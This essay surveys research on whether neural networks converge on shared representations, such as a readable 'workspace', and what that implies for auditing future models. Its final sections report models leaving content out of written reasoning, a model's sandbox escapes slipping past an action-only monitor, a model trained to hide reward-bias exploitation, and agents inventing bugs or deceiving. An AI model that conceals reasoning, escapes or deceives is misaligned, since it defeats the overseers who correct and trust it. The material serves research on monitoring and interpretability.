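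Training can favour having fewer agreements only indirectly, through quantities it penalises, such as prediction error and the size of the weights. A stream of several thousand numbers can't hold 60,000 directions for one concept without interference, which makes predictions worse. Weight decay, the standard penalty on the squares of the weights, also favours a shared format. To pick up a concept at full strength from 200 perpendicular directions, a reader needs a weight of 1 along each, so the squares add up to 200, compared with 1 for a single shared direction.

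But weight decay doesn't favour economy in general. Suppose a signal of strength 1 can travel over one connection, or over two duplicates that each carry half:

| Penalty on each weight | One connection of 1 | Two connections of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its square | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its absolute size | 1 | 1 |
| log(1 + its absolute size) | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Weight decay penalises the duplicates less than the single connection, which is consistent with the redundant copies that built up in Schiffman's addition networks. The logarithmic penalty does the opposite. So the same training run can favour both a shared message format and duplicated components, and the developers' choice of penalty affects how strongly it favours each.

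### How a shared direction could win

Even if every component would benefit from a common format, hundreds of them still have to converge on the same one. In the commentaries on the J-space by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda calls this a coordination problem and suggests how training might solve it.

Nanda gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". It looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the token "Jordan", before the text has shown which of them it will need. Many later circuits might use "basketball", and they should treat other basketball players in the same way, so it helps to have one consistent direction for the concept. Nanda compares this to good code with clear APIs, the published interfaces through which programs use one another. If only one circuit reads what another produces, he adds, the pair may not use the shared direction.

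Engineers use publish and subscribe when the sender doesn't know its receivers. A similar constraint applies in training, because a transformer processes earlier tokens without access to later ones.

Nanda hypothesizes that training favours the direction that makes the model output the word. On any one text, only a few of the relevant circuits are active, and the update may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction. If these directions tend to align even slightly with the output direction, the aligned parts add up over many updates and the rest cancel.

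For example, let each update add 0.1 along the word's output direction and 1 in a random direction perpendicular to it. The aligned part grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the random part grows roughly with its square root:

| Updates | Aligned part | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | about 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 100 |

Real updates aren't independent, however. Once several readers use some direction, the gradient pushes writers towards it too, so an early convention could become the shared format even if it had nothing to do with the output. Such a format might be harder to find with the Jacobian lens. Researchers could test between the two accounts by replacing the output matrix at intervals during training. If a stable shared format still formed, it would not need the output direction as an anchor.

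### When few solutions work

Hard tasks might lead different networks to similar solutions because few solutions work. Daniel Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao called this the contravariance principle, since the variety of solutions falls as difficulty rises. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories.

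By that definition, A can't have more solutions than B, but A's solutions needn't resemble one another. If B has a hundred solutions and A rules out 98 of them, the remaining two might be the two that differ most from each other.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a stronger result under explicit assumptions. They compare two networks in two ways. Alignment is weak if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations at a layer into the other's. It is strong if individual units match one to one, apart from their scale. The first theorem says that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment of the units that the task uses:

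share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the earlier layer, and m is the fewest units a network of that design can use there and still do the task equally well. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600, at least 60 percent must match.

The proof relies on the nonlinear function. A common choice outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph has a kink at zero. A linear map can stretch and mix such graphs, but it can't move a kink. If a unit in one network bends at x = 0 and all the units in the other bend at x = 1, no linear map can produce the first unit's output from the others. A unit counts as used only if the data fall on both sides of its kink and the next layer depends on its output.

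A second theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer and shows that unit-by-unit matches then spread backwards through the network. It requires every layer to be minimal, with no redundant units. It also excludes a set of exceptional weights that random draws would have zero probability of producing. Trained weights are not random draws, however, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge they have not shown that training avoids the exceptions.

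The theorems assume more than equal success at a task. The "clock" and "pizza" networks both learn modular addition, but their scores for the right answer follow different patterns, so their final layers need not be weakly aligned. Minimality is also doubtful in networks with many redundant copies. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a model with very many weights may still use most of the units in each layer, and point out that larger language models keep making better predictions. They propose narrowing or pruning layers to measure how much of each layer a model uses.

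For transformers, they find that the units in MLP layers and the attention heads should match, while the residual stream should agree only up to a linear map. The result for the residual stream fits McCann's Pythia runs, which used different rotations of the stream. The result for attention heads fits less well with Bali and colleagues' finding that heads in the middle layers were the least consistent between runs. Those models may not meet the assumptions, or the corresponding heads may be in different layers, which their matching did not allow.

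Experiments give the general principle moderate support. Yamins and Nayebi cite work on recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more similar between runs, even as the weights became more different. The networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on logic gates also had fewer competing explanations when they had more gates to learn, up to a point.

None of this favours engineers' designs in particular. If the only workable solution to a hard task were disorganised, the theorems would predict that every network learns that same disorganised solution. Contravariance can explain why networks learn similar solutions, but a match with a programmer's design would need another explanation.

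### Changing the goal

Simulated evolution lets researchers vary the pressures directly. A program starts with random networks, copies the best performers with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. If the goal stays fixed, the resulting networks are usually non-modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because there is almost always a new connection between modules that improves performance.

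In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved modular logic circuits by switching the goal every 20 generations between tasks that shared the same subproblems. To see why this could work, suppose a network has to report whether there is an object in both the left and right halves of an image, and later whether there is one in either half. A network with a separate detector for each half only has to change its last step. Kashtan and Alon suggest that the switching moves the population to a region where good solutions for all the goals lie close together, and that the networks there are modular.

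Parnas's reason for using interfaces applies here even without a programmer, since an interface helps when it can keep the effects of a change within one module. According to *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), goals that vary at random do not produce modules, and modularity declines when the goals stop varying. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* adds that the effect of changing goals on modularity appears only at certain rates of change and not in some types of network.

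Language model training is a poor match for these experiments. Different texts share subproblems such as grammar and arithmetic, but each training step averages over a large mixture, so the overall goal hardly changes. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a closer counterpart. In its model of gene regulation, one set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions while preserving an old pattern in others. Modules help by keeping the two requirements from interfering with each other, even when the goals don't change. A language model likewise has to handle many kinds of text with one set of weights. However, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that requiring a second pattern raised modularity more in networks with fewer connections, so the effect may be weaker in densely connected transformers.

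### Charging for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and charged for connections instead. Their networks saw eight pixels, four on each side, and had to report whether both sides contained an object. One group evolved for accuracy alone. The other also had to keep the total squared length of its connections low, although this affected selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the researchers compared 50 runs of each kind. They also moved networks with perfect scores to a new task and counted the generations they needed to adapt:

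| Median result, except in the second row | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score measures how far the connections inside modules exceed the number expected in a random network with equally many connections.

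When Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection penalty and modularity, they found many non-modular networks with perfect scores, so the task did not force modularity. But the good networks with the lowest penalty were modular. The penalty therefore induces modularity, and easier adaptation is a by-product. Modularity also rose somewhat on a task that needed all eight pixels together, so a higher modularity score alone doesn't show that a network has found real subproblems, and the separation of left from right is better evidence.

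Gradient descent can also produce modules when training penalises long connections. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to move through grid worlds. They gave every neuron a position, applied a logarithmic penalty that increased with the length of a connection, and periodically swapped neurons' positions to shorten the important connections. Separate modules emerged for movement along each axis. Removing either the distance weighting or the swaps made the networks less modular.

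In the worlds with moving obstacles, a strong penalty separated the modules completely. In another world, the network had to go to one of two keys, and both modules kept using the signal that identified the right key because both needed it. Unlike the evolved networks, these lost a moderate amount of performance when they became modular. With a stronger penalty, they also relied more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles. Some of the separation may therefore have come from dropping information whose connections added too much to the penalty.

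Ordinary language model training does not penalise distance between neurons, and adding two distant neurons' signals to the residual stream takes no more computation than adding two neighbours'. This may help explain why dense networks are only slightly more modular than shuffled copies of themselves.

### Supplying modules or a workspace

Developers can also build the divisions into a network before training, but the results suggest that a boundary alone does little to make the parts specialise. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that structurally separate parts of a network generally take on separate functions only when the separation is extreme. Specialisation also required inputs with separable features, and it appeared more readily when the network had few resources. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* similarly concludes from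 theory that an architecture can guarantee that there are modules to combine, but not that each one learns a useful part of the task.

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) added a small workspace to transformers and to networks of separate modules. Each module, or each token position in a transformer, acts as a specialist. At each stage, the specialists compete to write to a few memory slots. In one version, only a fixed number with the highest scores can write. All the specialists then read the slots and update their states.

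If 100 specialists all attend to one another, the network makes 10,000 comparisons. If they communicate through eight shared slots instead, it makes 1,600, with 800 to write and 800 to read. Goyal and colleagues argue that the narrow channel also forces specialists to develop a common language and encourages them to specialise. In their comparisons, both the global channel and a memory that persists between stages were important to performance.

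But a workspace saves computation only when designers build it in. An ordinary transformer makes all its comparisons whether or not the weights use them, so training does not favour a workspace as a way to avoid them. A narrow channel also pushes specialists towards a common language only if they depend on the channel. For example, He and Wu's network with direct access to all the records hardly used its workspace.

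### What human text and human designs carry in

Some of the resemblance may come more directly from people, who designed the residual stream and the expert router. Such design choices can affect features that seem to come from the data. In Fu and colleagues' LSTM, for example, residual connections affected the last-digit features.

Human text may contribute too. Words are already a format shared by many writers and readers, and a model that predicts words has to learn a direction for outputting each one. These directions would give the model's components a ready-made set of labels to converge on. Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude's base model, which has only learned to predict text, already has a workspace, and that later training adds the assistant's point of view.

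Descriptions of software in the training data are a less likely cause. A model can learn to explain how a blackboard system works without organising its own weights like one, because training penalises only errors in the text it predicts.

Human text can't explain every match. Li and Webb's small networks developed abstract labels from artificial token patterns when the patterns were varied enough. To test whether a shared workspace can also develop without human text, researchers could train a transformer on protein sequences or simulated physical events, build a Jacobian lens from that vocabulary, and swap intermediate results to see whether many later processes use the same format. If they do, a shared workspace doesn't require human language. Repeating the test in a network without a residual stream would show whether it requires that human-designed bus.

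## What convergence would let us predict about future systems

Even if researchers found a shared workspace in a network trained only on protein sequences, that wouldn't show that the next large language model will have one. Similarities among existing models reflect how developers have trained networks so far, and those methods keep changing.

### From past models to the next one

The inference has three premises and a conclusion:

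1. Several separately trained models have organisation X.
2. They have it because of certain conditions in their training.
3. The next model's training will meet the same conditions.
4. Therefore the next model will probably have X.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how well agreement among models predicts what the next one will do. If n independent draws from a population all have a feature, and nothing else is known, the next draw has it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For three models that agree, the probability is 4/5. If they share so much of their design and data that they amount to one draw, it is 2/3. The rule doesn't apply to a model from a different population, so most of the risk lies in assuming that conditions will stay the same.

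The conditions for a workspace include the pressures on the model, its architecture and its training signal. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a shared format helps a model that has to chain steps of reasoning and apply general operations in arbitrary contexts. That pressure could weaken if a model always writes out its intermediate steps, and so has less need to hold them internally, or if it has memorised the answers and has no intermediate steps to hold. The paper mainly covers large, fully trained models and leaves open whether smaller ones have a smaller workspace, a less reliable one or none.

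Even a well-supported trend may fail if architecture changes abruptly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an example. The no-CoT time horizon is how long a task would take a person if a model can solve it half the time without writing down any reasoning. From data covering 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes, and did much better than earlier models on tasks that require many steps in sequence. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. If so, the forecasters were extrapolating from ordinary transformers to a different kind of network. The two looped models that Wang and Reid examined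 did develop a workspace, but its contents did not persist as a blackboard's would.

Ordinary progress in training is another possible explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves with some architectural changes, but also with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model can therefore become much better at such reasoning without any change in architecture.

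The training signal is the hardest condition to judge because nobody knows which part of it matters. Predicting text seems to be enough to produce a workspace, since Claude's base model already has one, but a system trained on something other than text might develop a different structure.

### A prediction tested in Claude

The workspace account has already led to one prediction that could have failed. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves in that situation, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

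The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random point in each, and asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next. To produce a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer without them. During training, they scored only the reflection, not the work on the task.

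In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and invented one by editing the code. The model summarised the agent's progress, and a grader scored each summary from 0 (openly admitting the bug was invented) to 1 (presenting it as real). The other test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees.

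After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more active in the J-space while the model read the test material. The researchers removed the J-lens vectors for these and similar words, 176 of them in the first test and 63 in the second, and ran both tests again:

| Average dishonesty score | Invented bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
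| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original model, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Reflection-trained model, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the invented-bug test, removing the vectors eliminated nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The role-play results are much weaker. Removing the vectors made the original model more deceptive too, and the trained model kept about three quarters of its advantage (0.25 out of 0.33), so most of that improvement must come from something other than the listed words.

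In the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda calls the experiment "very cool" but thinks it gives little support to the workspace account, because various theories of how language models work could have motivated the same training. This is a good objection about the model's behaviour, since anyone who expects a model to absorb the values in its training text would also expect thousands of reflections on honesty to make it more honest. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on written reasoning improved a model's performance even after the written reasoning was dropped.

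The removal experiment is more specific, since it shows that the improvement in one of the two tests depended on directions tied to words. But the researchers chose those words because training had made them more active, and other theories could also allow an honest model to depend on representations of honesty. Removing equally active vectors for unrelated words would be a useful comparison.

The experiment also provides little evidence about future systems, because it used a Claude model and all the conditions for a workspace held. Repeating it on another developer's model would test the inference more directly.

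### Reasoning in vectors

The training signal changes most in models that reason in vectors instead of text. A reasoning model usually writes its thoughts as tokens and reads them back. Suppose its final vector gives "left" a probability of 0.5 and "right" 0.4. The model writes "left", and the next step starts from that word. In a design called Coconut, the model feeds back the final vector instead of the word, so the next step can still use both options. Researchers call such a vector a continuous or latent thought.

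These vectors never have to become words, so they might stop resembling them. Nanda warns that tools that translate activations into language may break on models trained heavily in this kind of reasoning, because the models' representations may drift away from directions with a clear meaning in human language.

A small chess experiment suggests that a model may also make no use of the content of its latent thoughts. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to use latent thoughts before choosing a move, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded good legal moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 percent.

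To test whether the model relied on its latent thoughts, Kshirsagar replaced them with a single fixed vector, and then with random noise of the same size. The model played as well as before in both cases. Deleting the thoughts did slight harm, but replacing them with zeros cut legal moves to 9 percent. The model evidently needed something in those positions but made no detectable use of its content. Kshirsagar concludes that training with latent thoughts improved the model's weights, and that the thoughts did not serve as a scratchpad during play.

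An auditor who finds no readable content in a latent thought should therefore first swap latent thoughts between two problems. If the answers don't change, the thoughts contain no hidden reasoning that affects those answers.

Developers can also train latent thoughts to stay close to language. *CoLT* (2026) divides a written chain of reasoning into equal stretches and trains each latent thought to encode the same information as one stretch, so 60 tokens might become six latent thoughts that each encode ten tokens. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains its model with one score for the answer and another for how well the latent thoughts can be turned into a written explanation. Any readability in these models comes from this training, and it could disappear if a developer dropped the extra score to save computation. The explanation could also describe a vector's contents accurately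 but be wrong about which of them the model uses.

### Four forecasts

The claim that models converge on a shared workspace is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong about a particular system. It supports at least four forecasts:

1. **New text transformers.** A capable new model from any developer will pass intermediate results through middle-layer directions tied to output words. Multi-step sums are a good test, because swapping different intermediate numbers should lead to different answers. The forecast fails if researchers can locate an intermediate number by another method and change the answer by swapping it there, while swaps along the word directions do nothing. A model that can't do the sums silently would not count either way.

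2. **Models that generate images.** These will develop a visual part of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues make this prediction themselves, on the grounds that a workspace may take its format from whatever the model has to produce. It fails if such a model plans its pictures entirely through word directions. If models that read images but write only text also have a visual part, the explanation in terms of output is wrong.

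3. **Models that reason in vectors.** Without a training score that ties them to language, latent thoughts will keep a shared format but become harder to read as words. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with such a score and one without. The forecast fails if both stay equally readable. It also fails if the copy without the score uses a separate format for each kind of task.

4. **Practised tasks.** As a model repeats a multi-step task in training, it will depend less on its workspace for that task. Researchers could save copies of the model along the way and remove the most active J-lens vectors from each. The forecast fails if the removal does as much harm to the last copy as to the first one that had mastered the task.

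The forecast about text transformers is the safest because it changes the fewest conditions, although Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic result in Qwen. The forecast about vectors is closer to a guess. It assumes that many parts of the model will need the same intermediate results, but the chess model's moves did not depend on what its latent thoughts contained.

### What an auditor could do with a forecast

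Developers now oversee AI agents partly by reading what the agents write while they reason. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a valuable but fragile opportunity. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are getting weaker, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), bases this on tests of models before their release.

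*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, states that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

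Monitoring only a model's actions is not a full substitute. In the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes, 45 percent of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

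If a model does more of its reasoning silently, a workspace would be a good place for auditors to start looking for it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in its reward models (the programs that score answers during training) and to conceal this aim. One such bias was to score recipes higher if they included chocolate. Even when the model was about to answer "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens readout. They never appeared in the readout for a comparison model, and the older logit lens did not reveal them. Nanda was very impressed, but points out that narrow training of this kind can keep the subject active in a model all the time, so an aim that arose naturally might be harder to spot.

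An auditor can't infer what is in a model's workspace just from knowing that it has one. Claude's base model and the finished assistant both have workspaces, but the contents differ on the same text. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and no longer feeling pain, the assistant's readout contained "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user had finished the sentence. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels".

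An auditor also has to build a new lens for each model, because even repeated training runs of one design store the same features along different directions. Nanda's team built a rough lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors, so an accurate forecast would save little computing. It would mainly help auditors interpret an empty readout, which is weak evidence of innocence if the model has a workspace and no evidence if it doesn't.

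Even a good lens could miss a harmful habit. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour reinforced often enough in training might bypass the workspace, as Claude's line-breaking does. A plan might also involve a concept with no single-token name, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readouts. They therefore do not consider monitoring the J-space alone sufficient. An auditor who has seen a model misbehave can still check whether the workspace was involved by removing the relevant vectors and running the model again. If the behaviour continues, the cause may lie in circuits that the lens does not show.
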